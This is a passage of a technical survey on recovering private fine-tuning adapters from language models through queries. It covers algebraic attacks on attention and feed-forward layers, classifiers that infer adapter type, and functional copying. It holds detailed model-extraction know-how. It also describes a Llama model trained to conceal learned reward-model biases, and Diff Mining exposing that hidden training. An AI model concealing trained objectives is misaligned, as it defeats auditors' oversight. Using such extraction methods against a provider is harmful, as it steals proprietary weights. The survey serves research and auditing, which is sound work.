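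R(m) = Σⱼ cⱼrⱼ/(m + rⱼ), where cⱼ = vⱼᵀa.

Suppose one head has r = 1 and c = 2, and a second has r = 3 and c = 1. Then R(m) = 2/(m + 1) + 3/(m + 3), which equals 1.75, 1.267, 1 and 0.829 for one to four copies. These four values determine the four unknowns, r and c for each head. The logarithm of each r gives that head's exact score difference.

The attacker doesn't yet know which values from different queries belong to the same head. Suppose the score differences are 0.2 and 0.5 for one choice of a, and 0.1 and 0.7 for another. A query with the sum of the two a vectors gives 0.9 and 0.6. Scores are linear in a, so 0.2 belongs with 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.1, since the other pairing would have given 0.3 and 1.2. After matching the heads, the attacker can solve linear equations for all the matrices. The method takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H heads of width d. With 8 heads of width 128, that is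 524,273 queries for 132,096 parameters.

Kim and Kim tested the method on random heads. With 180-digit answers, it recovered every head in every run, with errors below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They then rounded only the answers to double precision, the usual 64-bit format with about 16 significant digits, and counted a run as successful if the error stayed below 0.01:

| Width | Heads | Successful runs out of 100 |
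|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |

Sums of similar fractions are hard to tell apart. With one copy (m = 1), 1/(m + 1) + 1/(m + 1.1) is 0.9762, while the single fraction 2/(m + 1.05) is 0.9756. With four copies, the gap shrinks to 0.00004. The problem gets worse as heads are added. In separate tests with small added errors, the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the error in the answers, but the multiplying factor varied by more than eight orders of magnitude across models.

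### Deep stacks of attention

A deep network adds another problem, because later layers receive only the outputs of earlier ones. Shahverdi and colleagues' paper lists the identifiability of deep softmax attention as an open problem, since a proof was available only for single-head attention without softmax. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) has since settled the question for a stack of single-head softmax layers.

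For almost all weights, the input-output function uniquely determines what Konda calls the effective parameters. These are the product of all the layers' value matrices, and each layer's score matrix rewritten to act on the original input vectors instead of the previous layer's output. Konda credits Henry, Marchetti and Kohn with the general conjecture that this holds when any positive, one-to-one function replaces the exponential in softmax. The proof covers softmax itself and other cases where the function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. The conjecture remains open for functions that aren't analytic.

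The proof uses tokens that are nearly identical. If all the tokens equal some vector m, every weighted average of them is m, so attention leaves them alone and the output reveals the product of the value matrices. Now take two tokens, m + εc and m − εc, where ε is small, and leave the value matrices aside. After one layer with score matrix M, their average and half their difference (the contrast) are approximately

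average: m + ε²(mᵀMc)c, contrast: ε³(cᵀMc)c.

The first layer moves the average by an amount proportional to ε² and shrinks the contrast from order ε to order ε³. The second layer therefore starts with a contrast of order ε³ and moves the average by order ε⁶. The third layer moves it by order ε¹⁸ and the fourth by order ε⁵⁴.

Because each layer first appears at its own power of ε, the attacker can recover the layers in turn. The ε² term gives the first score matrix. The attacker then computes the first layer exactly, subtracts its whole contribution from the output, and reads the second score matrix from the ε⁶ term. The same steps recover the later layers.

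Suppose the provider adapted the query matrix in every layer of such a stack and left the public value matrices unchanged. If the value matrices are invertible, the attacker can convert each effective score matrix back to that layer's own score matrix. If the layer's public key matrix has independent rows, the attacker can then recover the query matrix, as before. All the updates are therefore identifiable, however many layers the provider adapted.

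### How quickly depth hides a layer

Knowing that the weights are unique doesn't make them easy to find. For the one-dimensional case with m = c = 1, every score matrix equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the first layer moves the average by 0.01 and the second by only about a millionth. The table gives this shift for four layers, along with two of Konda's results for softmax:

| Layer | Shift in the average | Lowest derivative that involves it | Power by which its effect shrinks |
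|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻² | 3rd | 1 |
| 2 | about 10⁻⁶ | 7th | 5 |
| 3 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 19th | 17 |
| 4 | about 10⁻⁵⁴ | 55th | 53 |

An attacker who measured the derivatives of the outputs at zero input, up to the 54th order, would learn nothing about the fourth layer's scores. The order is one higher than the power of ε because the leading term also contains a factor of m.

The last column shows how the derivative matrix's singular values shrink when every query and key matrix is multiplied by a small number t. Those for the first layer shrink in proportion to t, and those for the fourth in proportion to t⁵³. Halving t therefore makes the fourth layer's effect about 9 quadrillion times weaker. Konda confirmed these powers numerically with 110-digit arithmetic. At t = 0.02, the smallest singular value was about 4 × 10⁻⁹².

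Ordinary software can treat such weak effects as zero. Konda built a three-layer stack with 96 weights, in which 52 independent combinations of weight changes affect the outputs to first order and 44 do not. A standard rank calculation in double precision, which ignored singular values below 10⁻¹⁰ times the largest, found only 40 of the 52, missing the 12 that belonged to the third layer. At the smallest scale tested, the same cutoff gave 40 even with 120-digit arithmetic, so the cutoff was partly responsible. The tangent-space test for adapters carries the same risk, since a low computed rank may mean that some directions have very weak effects rather than none.

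In another test, Konda assumed everything was known except one number in the second layer. With random noise of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in an output close to 1, the typical error in the unknown number was 0.5 per cent. With noise of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand times larger, the typical error was 131 per cent.

A layer can also hide all later scores. If its score matrix is zero, it gives every token equal weight, so all the tokens come out identical and later layers can change them only through their value matrices. With two tokens, the same happens if M is skew-symmetric (Mᵀ = −M), because cᵀMc is then always zero and the contrast vanishes. In a three-layer stack whose second layer has such a matrix, no number of two-token queries can show whether the third layer's score matrix is zero. Using three or more tokens that don't lie on a line avoids the problem for nonzero skew-symmetric matrices.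 Konda classifies these cases completely for two softmax layers, but some remain open for deeper stacks.

Real transformers don't fit this model, which has one head per layer and no causal mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones. It also lacks skip connections, normalization and feed-forward layers. Skip connections make the largest difference, because they carry the contrast past each layer at its original size. A short calculation shows that every layer then moves the average at order ε². This removes the extreme loss of sensitivity, but also the different powers of ε that the proof uses to tell the layers apart. As Shahverdi and colleagues point out, a block with skip connections and zero weights also passes its input through unchanged, so a deeper network can behave exactly like a shallower one.

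### Second derivatives of feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers have no softmax to invert, and each adds up the outputs of many hidden neurons. Older attacks on ReLU networks looked for the inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. GELU and SiLU, the activations in many transformers, are smooth, so they have no such switching points, but they have curvature.

Suppose neuron j computes φ(wⱼᵀx + bⱼ), and the layer multiplies the result by a weight before adding it to an output. The matrix of second derivatives of that output, called its Hessian, is

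Σⱼ γⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where γⱼ combines the neuron's output weight with the curvature φ″ at that input. Other outputs of the layer have different γⱼ but the same matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ. An attacker with several Hessians can therefore look for a set of rank-1 pieces that explains all of them.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the Hessians for two outputs, written row by row, are [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and [[3, 2], [2, 2]]. Subtracting the first from the second gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has rank 1 and comes from the direction (1, 1). Twice the first minus the second gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which also has rank 1 and comes from (1, 0). Every other nonzero combination, except multiples of these two, has rank 2, so (1, 1) and (1, 0) must be the directions of the two neurons' weights. Their signs are still unknown at this stage, because a weight vector w and its negative −w give the same matrix.

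*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) tested this on small vision transformers that classify images. Each feed-forward layer had 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, and the attack could send any vector into the layer and read its full output. It estimated second derivatives by changing one or two inputs slightly and comparing the outputs. This took 8,193 queries around a single point and gave the Hessians of all the outputs at once. The attack then formed 16 random mixtures of these Hessians and searched for 128 directions that fit all 16.

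Across three models of each type, the average cosine between a recovered direction and the true one, ignoring sign, was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. About 87 per cent of directions for GELU and 91 per cent for SiLU had a cosine above 0.9. A cosine of 0.92 is an angle of about 23 degrees, so the recovery is close but not exact. Hasan and Vassilev then kept the directions fixed and fitted the remaining weights with 12,000 further queries. When the fitted layer replaced the original, the classifiers gave the same answer as before on 93 per cent of test images for GELU and 95 per cent for SiLU.

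Recovery depended on the number of mixtures, much as recovering an adapter depends on the number of equations. With 4 mixtures, there are fewer equations than unknowns, and the search could fit the Hessians well without recovering any direction to a cosine of 0.9. With 8, the solution was locally unique in all six models but sensitive to error, with average condition numbers of 90 for GELU and 196 for SiLU. With 16, the condition numbers fell to 26 and 45, and recovery became reliable.

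Rounding the model's outputs to four decimal places cut the attack's average cosine for a GELU model from 0.92 to 0.33, but using input steps 30 times larger brought it back to 0.92. The attack estimates a second derivative by dividing by the square of the input step, so a small step magnifies rounding errors.

### Gated layers from Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Most recent language models use a different feed-forward layer, the gated linear unit (GLU). Each hidden neuron multiplies two numbers, φ(gᵀx) and uᵀx, where g holds its gate weights and u its value weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovers such layers from public models, again with direct access to them.

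As before, second derivatives suggest directions for the gate weights. The attack finds the rest by comparing the outputs at x and −x. SiLU and GELU share the ReLU identity used above, φ(s) − φ(−s) = s. For SiLU, φ(2) is 1.762 and φ(−2) is −0.238, which differ by 2. Because negating x also negates uᵀx, adding the two outputs leaves (gᵀx)(uᵀx) for each neuron, with no activation function. The sign of this term shows which way g points. The difference between the outputs doesn't depend on the sign of g, and the attack uses it to find the lengths of the gate weights and all the other weights.

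The table gives the typical error in the recovered layer's output, as a share of the output's size:

| Layer | Arithmetic in the target | Part recovered | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 64-bit | All 1,024 inputs, 128 of 1,024 outputs | Below 0.001% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 64-bit | 256 of 2,048 inputs, 128 of 2,048 outputs | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 64-bit | All 1,152 inputs and outputs | 0.5% |
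| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | 16-bit | 192 of 1,024 inputs, 512 of 1,024 outputs | 4.6% |

In the Llama test, the attack recovered all 8,192 gate directions almost exactly; the lowest cosine was 0.9999. In the 64-bit Qwen tests, between 84 and 97 per cent of the entries in each recovered matrix were within one rounding step of the stored weight. In the last row, which is closer to how companies run models, the typical gate direction was still accurate, but the worst had a cosine of 0.05 and only 2 per cent of the weights were exactly right. The four tests with 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic had median errors between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and none reproduced every stored weight.

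The full attack used about 28.5 million queries for each of three Qwen layers. Shi and Fu estimate that their attacks would take between 27 hours and 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per query.

Even a 1 per cent error in recovering a layer may be too large for finding an adapter. If the adapter changes the layer's output by only 1 per cent, subtracting the public weights from the recovered weights could leave mostly recovery error. It makes more sense to treat the public weights as known from the start and solve only for the update.

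### From an isolated block to a whole model

All these methods need inputs that a language-model service doesn't accept. The attention methods use arbitrary real-valued vectors as tokens. The feed-forward attacks need inputs that differ by a small step in one coordinate, and Shi and Fu's attack also needs both x and −x. Someone who can send only text can't give a layer such inputs. Shi and Fu also send some inputs that are hundreds of times larger than others, but normalization makes a feed-forward layer's inputs nearly equal in size. Kim and Kim's method needs identical copies of a token to get identical scores, but rotary position encoding makes the score depend on each copy's position.

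These methods also need the component's own output, but a service returns logits computed after all the later layers have acted. Shi and Fu say that deriving a block's responses from the final outputs remains unsolved. They say the main step missing from an attack on a complete model is a procedure that handles attention, skip connections and preceding blocks.

Konda's uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to text inputs either. It assumes that two networks agree on every real-valued input near zero, but text provides only a discrete set of inputs. Two different functions can agree on such a set, as sin(πx) and 0 do at every whole number. Konda shows that a suitable finite set of inputs can distinguish nearby weights, but those inputs are freely chosen vectors, and choosing them efficiently is an open problem.

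### What a public base changes

Knowing the base model removes part of the difficulty. If the adapter changes a single layer, the querier can compute that layer's inputs and run the later layers on any guess about its output. Working backwards from the logits to that output is still hard, and how hard depends on how many unknown numbers the adapter introduces for each prompt.

For some adapters, only a few attention weights are unknown. Suppose the adapter changes only the query matrix in one layer of Llama 3 8B, and the service accepts two-token prompts and adds nothing to them. The first token can attend only to itself, so the adapter doesn't affect it. At the second token, each of the layer's 32 heads divides its attention between the two tokens. The adapter therefore affects the output only through 32 unknown attention weights, one per head, and the logits after the second token give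 up to 4,095 equations for them.

The querier can search for the 32 weights that make the full base model reproduce the logits. Inverting the sigmoid for each head then gives 32 exact linear equations for ΔW. As at the output layer, the querier needs at least 4,096 prompts to cover every input direction.

This is a short derivation, not a published method. It works only if exactly one set of 32 weights fits each answer, which the 4,095 equations make likely but don't guarantee. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token would give an unreliable equation, for the reason given earlier. With a prompt of T tokens, the layer has 32 × T(T − 1)/2 unknown weights, which exceeds the number of equations once T reaches 17. A long system prompt could therefore rule the method out even if the querier knew its text.

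The pseudoinverse method described earlier uses one-token prompts to estimate, to first order, how an adapter on the value matrix changes that matrix's output. Solving the full nonlinear equations instead would remove the linearization error, and the exact algebra used for the output layer could then recover ΔW.

Neither method works for the feed-forward gate matrix, because it has 14,336 outputs. Each one-token prompt then has more than three times as many unknowns as equations, so the querier can't solve the prompts one at a time. Only the low rank of ΔW connects the prompts, and to use it the querier has to fit them all together through the full model with the Gauss–Newton search, which again needs a good starting point.

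## What has been recovered from real adapted models?

Searches of preprint archives and the web on 6 December 2026 found no study that recovers an intermediate layer's ΔW from a complete language model's outputs and measures the error in the recovered weights. Researchers have recovered less detailed information from adapted models, some of it useful. They have used outputs alone to infer the type of fine-tuning, a rough range for the rank and the subject of the training data. They have also identified which services run the same adapter, and have trained working copies.

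### Recognizing the type of fine-tuning

Yao and colleagues ran the most direct tests of a private adapter on a public base. Their method reduces the differences between the base model's outputs and the adapted model's to summary statistics. These cover the size of the differences, how far the two models disagree about the ranking of the answers, the gap between the top two scores, and the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Averaging the statistics over batches of 100 inputs gives one profile per service.

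A logistic regression, a simple classifier, is trained on the profiles of services whose fine-tuning method is known, then used to label other services. Depending on the base model, the possible labels include LoRA, full fine-tuning, small extra layers added to the network, and a retrained output layer. LoRA services get a second label for whether the rank is low (up to 16), middle (17 to 128) or high (above 128). All the services were built for the study, and no commercial service was queried.

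Most of the tests used MNLI, a task with three possible answers about how two sentences relate. AG News is a task of sorting news articles by topic. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 are small text models that here act as classifiers:

| Base model and task | Type correct (chance: 1 in 4) | Rank range correct (chance: 1 in 3) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 8 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 21 of 24 | 7 of 12 |
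| DeBERTa-v3, MNLI | 12 of 18 | 4 of 9 |
| DeBERTa-v3, AG News | 15 of 18 | 8 of 9 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, all four results for type are better than chance, but for rank only the two scores of 8 out of 9 are better than chance. Yao and colleagues describe their output as a bound on the adapter's structure and do not claim to recover its weights or exact rank. They also warn that a confident classifier alone is not evidence that adapters in general can be extracted.

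The samples are very small. For BERT, 8 correct out of 12 is compatible with a true accuracy from 39 to 86 per cent. That range may be too narrow, because several of the cases share one trained model and differ only in the test inputs. The BERT adapters had ranks 8, 64 and 256, so the nine rank cases could come from as few as three adapters. Random guessing would get the rank range right for three independent adapters once in 27 tries. In a separate test of classification services with full logits, the classifier got the type right in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent in the table.

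The classifier also has to choose among the types it was built for. Yao and colleagues' detector for unfamiliar types flagged all 15 cases of a method that only rescales internal activations, and 42 of 60 cases of LoRA with ranks missing from the training data. It flagged none of the 15 cases of DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the length and direction of the weights separately.

These experiments didn't collect enough data to determine the weights. A service for MNLI returns three scores per query. A rank-64 update to one of BERT's 768 by 768 matrices has 94,208 free parameters, so determining that update alone would take more than 31,000 queries. The classification experiments used at most 5,000.

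### Matching services that run the same adapter

A profile can also help show whether two services run the same adapter. Yao and colleagues trained a scorer for this on pairs of profiles. In a matching pair, both profiles come from one adapter but from different test inputs. In a non-matching pair, the profiles come from two adapters with the same base model, task, rank and adapted matrices, which differ only in their training runs.

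The scorer reached an AUC of 0.940 (uncertainty interval 0.889 to 1) on five previously unseen BERT services, all with rank-64 adapters. In other words, a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair 94 per cent of the time. At a threshold that catches 95 per cent of true matches, the scorer also accepts 10 per cent of non-matching pairs. Someone who compares a suspect service with 100 similar but unrelated adapters can therefore expect about ten false matches. A high score can justify a closer look, but it can't prove that someone copied an adapter.

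### Why longer answers hide the adapter

The method mostly fails when a language model writes freely. On a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the classifier got the type right in 6 of 12 cases and did no better than chance on rank. The adapters clearly changed the logits, but the method did poorly because the two models soon wrote different text.

If the base model begins its answer with "Paris" and the adapted model begins with "The", their next scores follow different words and would differ even if the adapter had no further effect. Yao and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Over eight tokens, it averaged about 12 to 13 when each model continued its own text but only 0.4 to 0.6 when both read the same reference text, and collecting longer answers didn't help.

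With one-token answers, both models score the same prompt, so their contexts cannot diverge. This allowed the classifier to identify the adapter type in all 36 cases on Llama 3.1 8B and the rank range in all 27. With free-running text and the same number of test prompts, it was right 50 per cent of the time for type and 33 per cent for rank. Yao and colleagues treat the perfect scores as an explanation of the earlier failure rather than as a practical method, since few conversational services restrict answers to one token.

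A querier who receives logits along with the generated text can also avoid the problem by running the base model on that text. Both sets of logits then follow the same words at every position, as the equations for ΔW require. If the service returns only text, the querier lacks the adapted model's logits and can't compute the difference.

### What different interfaces give away

Yao and colleagues repeated the classification tests with less informative outputs and with adapters stored in a different form:

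| What the service returns | Type correct | Rank range correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | 42% | 78% |
| Logits rounded to two decimal places | 42% | 78% |
| Only the top-k scores | 50% | 67% |
| Top-k scores, coarsely rounded | 25% | 44% |
| Only the predicted label | 25% | 33% |
| Full logits, with the adapter refactored or padded to a higher rank | 42% | 78% |

The top-k scores can't contain more information than the full logits, since anyone with the logits can compute them. The apparent advantage for type amounts to one case in 12, and the disadvantage for rank to one case in 9, so both could easily be chance. As expected, refactoring and padding have no effect.

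Rounding to two decimal places also does not affect the classifier, though it can ruin an estimate of the weights, as earlier examples showed. The classifier depends on broad features, such as the typical size of a difference, which remain after rounding. A provider can therefore protect the weights by rounding and still reveal the type of adapter. Coarse rounding of the top-k scores reduced the leak but also cut the service's usefulness by about 10 per cent on the paper's measure.

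With labels alone, both results fall to chance. This applies to a passive method that reads the labels returned for a fixed set of inputs. Yao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who searches for inputs near the point where the label changes, and such a search might reveal more.

### When the local base is slightly wrong

Another test kept the BERT services fixed and changed only the querier's copy of the base, by rounding its weights, swapping its tokenizer, or training it for up to 100 further steps. The classifier still got the type right every time. Its accuracy on the rank range varied between 63 and 82 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when the copy matched exactly.

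The same changes would do more harm to an attempt to solve for the weights. After 100 steps of extra training, the typical output difference was 1.186 times as large as with the correct base, so the mismatch must have added an error at least about 19 per cent as large as the adapter's effect. If the error was roughly perpendicular to that effect, which is more typical of unrelated changes, it was about 64 per cent as large. Under the same assumption, rounding the base's weights to 8 bits added an error of about 8 per cent, even though the typical difference grew by only 0.3 per cent. A linear fit would absorb part of this error into ΔW. These percentages are rough estimates from the published ratios, which compare medians over many inputs.

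### Reading the subject of the training data

Output differences can also show what a fine-tune was about, even on unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the base and fine-tuned models on ordinary web pages. At each position it lists the tokens whose logits rose most, typically the top 100, and it counts how often each token appears in these lists. The paper recommends using about 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions in each.

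Their hardest test was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained to conceal what it had learned. (Reward models score a language model's answers during training.) One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it is unsuitable. The token "chocolate" was among the 100 most increased at 12.5 per cent of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language in another claim, was among them at 14.9 per cent. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims.

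They matched these tokens to claims that they already knew. An auditor without a list of those claims would see words such as "aluminum", "atomic" and "decimal" and would still have to work out what the training had done with them. The results also depend on the text used. A claim about colour words in Spanish answers left little trace on English web pages, but colour words ranked at the top on multilingual text.

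By the counts given earlier, full logits at 30,000 positions far exceed the minimum needed to solve for a low-rank update to one matrix. Diff Mining uses only a small part of this information, and it doesn't require knowing which layers changed or how later layers transform the change.

Sometimes the generated text is enough. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for one small Qwen model on 18 datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Each model then answered the same 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. A classifier had to name the domain of an adapter without having seen any other adapter trained on the same dataset:

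| Information used | Domain correct (chance: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 64% |
| Internal activations | 61% |
| Statistics of the adapter's weights | 42% |

Using only the text, without token probabilities, also gave 64 per cent. In the tests for adapter type, by contrast, text and labels revealed little. Training on medical data can change which words a model writes, but using rank 64 instead of rank 8 may not affect them at all. In a smaller test with five datasets, Rane found that changing the rank from 8 to 16 or 64 didn't change any prediction made from outputs.

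An adapter's weights, together with the public base, determine every output, so the outputs can't contain more information than the weights. Rane's weight statistics covered the sizes of the updates, their singular values and their distribution over layers. They left out the directions of the singular vectors, which contain nearly all the information in an adapter, as the parameter counts showed. The samples are also small. When Rane accounted for the dependence between adapters trained on the same dataset, the interval for outputs ran from 42 to 86 per cent, and the interval for weight statistics included chance.

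### Copies that behave like the target

A functional copy may be enough for someone who only wants to use the adapted model. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, made such copies of image classifiers, each a public vision transformer with a private rank-4 adapter. The attacker knows the class names and uses a language model to turn each one into varied descriptions of pictures. An image generator produces the pictures, and the attacker trains a new adapter on the target's outputs for them. A version that uses fewer queries sends the target only the pictures for which the copy has low confidence or predicts a class other than the intended one.

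With 10,000 queries, the best copy had a success rate of 96.60 per cent, which is its accuracy at recognizing indoor scenes (82.61 per cent) divided by the target's (85.52 per cent). This ratio doesn't measure how often the two models agree. Two models that are each right on 80 per cent of images could agree on as few as 60 per cent if they make their mistakes on different images.

The attack's success rate also depends on starting from the target's own base model. Across five tasks, it was 83 to 97 per cent with that base and 49 to 76 per cent with a different public model. Withholding probabilities had a smaller effect, with the accuracy of a simpler version of the attack falling from 75 to 67 per cent on a bird-recognition task when the target returned only labels. A provider who returns only labels can therefore hide the adapter's type from a passive classifier, but an attacker can still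 obtain a usable copy.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the copies by accuracy, but their set-up would also have suited a test of weight recovery. Adapters of rank 4 on all 48 attention matrices of such a model would have about 294,000 free parameters, and a new output layer for 67 types of scene would add about 52,000. If the target returned all 67 probabilities, 10,000 answers would contain 660,000 independent numbers, so by count alone they might have been enough to determine the weights. An image model also accepts inputs that vary almost continuously, unlike a model that takes only tokens.

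Among studies of language models, *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem considered here. It studies a company that trains a private adapter on another party's data. The protocols hide the data from the company but show the data's owner some results of each training step. The adapter changes query and value matrices in the upper blocks of RoBERTa-large. The attacker knows the base model and the adapter's shape and location, and fits a new adapter of the same shape through the full nonlinear model until the results match.

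In a sentiment task, an adapter fitted to the internal vectors for 32 examples agreed with the original on 99.2 per cent of test inputs. An adapter fitted to logits agreed on about 94 per cent, but only when the attacker added public sentences as extra queries. Logits for the training examples alone gave little or no advantage over training a model on the attacker's own data. On a two-class task, 32 examples provide 64 scores, while even a rank-1 update to one of RoBERTa-large's 1,024 by 1,024 matrices has 2,047 free parameters.

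That comparison also matters for interpreting the 94 per cent, because on the three easier tasks a model trained only on the attacker's own data already agreed with the target on up to 92.2 per cent of inputs. The attack gained most on the hardest task, where it reached between 82.9 and 93.0 per cent agreement, depending on the protocol, while the model trained only on the attacker's data reached at most 72.4 per cent. Xie and colleagues measure leakage by agreement, so these figures don't show how close the fitted update is to the real one.

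Identifying an adapter's structure first didn't reduce the number of queries needed to copy it. Yao and colleagues compared a two-stage attack, which identifies the structure and then trains an adapter of that kind, with plain distillation, which uses every query to train a copy. With the largest query budget, the two-stage copies agreed with the target 81.1 per cent of the time and the distilled copies 79.1 per cent. But in all three runs, the two-stage attack needed 200 queries to reach 80 per cent agreement, while distillation needed 100. To reach 82 per cent, the two-stage attack needed 2,000 queries in every run, while distillation needed 100 in one run and 2,000 in the other two.

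In a separate comparison with equal numbers of queries, the results were much worse. The target got 72.2 per cent of MNLI questions right, while an adapter trained directly with the inferred structure got 35.6 per cent, barely better than guessing among three answers. Giving the attacker the true structure didn't help, at 33.2 per cent, so the bottleneck was evidently the training. Training a separate copy first and then converting it into an adapter gave 51.7 per cent, but took about 4.5 times as much training.

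### The missing weight measurement

We can't tell from any of these copies how accurately anyone can recover ΔW. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) plant known low-rank changes in the down projections of small language models, then measure the recovery of behaviour separately from the distance to the original weights. The same design would suit a test of adapter recovery, but their repair methods work directly on the damaged weights, whereas a querier would have to work from logits.

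*Recover-LoRA* (2025) also fits adapters to logits, but to restore a damaged model's accuracy rather than to identify an existing adapter. It adds random noise to a model's key and value matrices, then trains adapters to match the original model's logits. Random noise normally has full rank, so a low-rank adapter can't cancel it exactly, and any accuracy regained this way comes without recovering the original weights.

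Other studies measure weight recovery but use more than the model's outputs. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) solves the reverse problem of recovering an unknown base model from the weights of several LoRA fine-tunes. *TrustErase* (2026) measures the error in reconstructed private factors, but gives the attacker a published version of the adapter. Shi and Fu recovered 81 per cent of about 9.4 million weights exactly in part of a Llama feed-forward layer by querying the layer in isolation. In its survey of attacks on language models, *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's function from stealing its components, and its example of stolen weights is again the output layer.

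A test on an intermediate layer would be simple to set up. Researchers could add a trained adapter to one matrix of a public model, give the fitting method only the logits, and report the size of the error in ΔW divided by the size of ΔW. An estimate of zero would score 1, so a useful method has to score clearly below 1.

### What recovered weights would add to a copy

A functional copy can also be merged into the base model if it is an adapter, so merging is a weaker reason to recover the original weights than it may seem. Yao and colleagues merged their copied adapters without losing accuracy. A copy that is a separate model can't be merged this way, and it takes more space. Their separate models took up 269 to 439 megabytes, compared with 10.2 megabytes for an adapter.

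The true update has a clearer advantage when someone combines it with another adapter, because the other adapter may change the matrix's input. In the earlier rank-1 example, the true update and a false one both turn (1, 1) into (3, −6, 0). If another adapter changes that input to (1, −1), the true update gives (1, −2, 0), but the false one still gives (3, −6, 0), which is three times too large. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Yao and colleagues ran only a limited test of combined adapters and left it out of their main claims. Wang and colleagues found that even a copy trained on the target's own training data matched it less well on unrelated images, though that copy used a different base.

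An owner who suspects that an adapter was stolen often doesn't need to recover its weights to prove it. The owner can run the original adapter on the public base and compare its logits with those from the suspect service. If they match on many varied prompts, that is strong evidence of copying. Recovered weights would be more useful if the thief had trained the adapter further or mixed it with others, because the outputs would no longer match but much of the original column and row spaces might remain. *Origin Tracer* (2025) tests whether a model is a LoRA fine-tune of a given base even when someone has disguised its weights, but it needs the inputs and outputs of each layer, which an ordinary service doesn't reveal.

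The weights can also give clues to the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) start from a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and use gradients to select matching documents from a large public collection. A news classifier trained on the selected documents reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen documents and 88 per cent for the expert benchmark. An auditor might get similar clues from the weights, as the earlier experiments with models trained to mention whales suggest. A functional copy trained on the model's answers to ordinary queries could miss such a hidden behaviour entirely, because none of those answers would show it.
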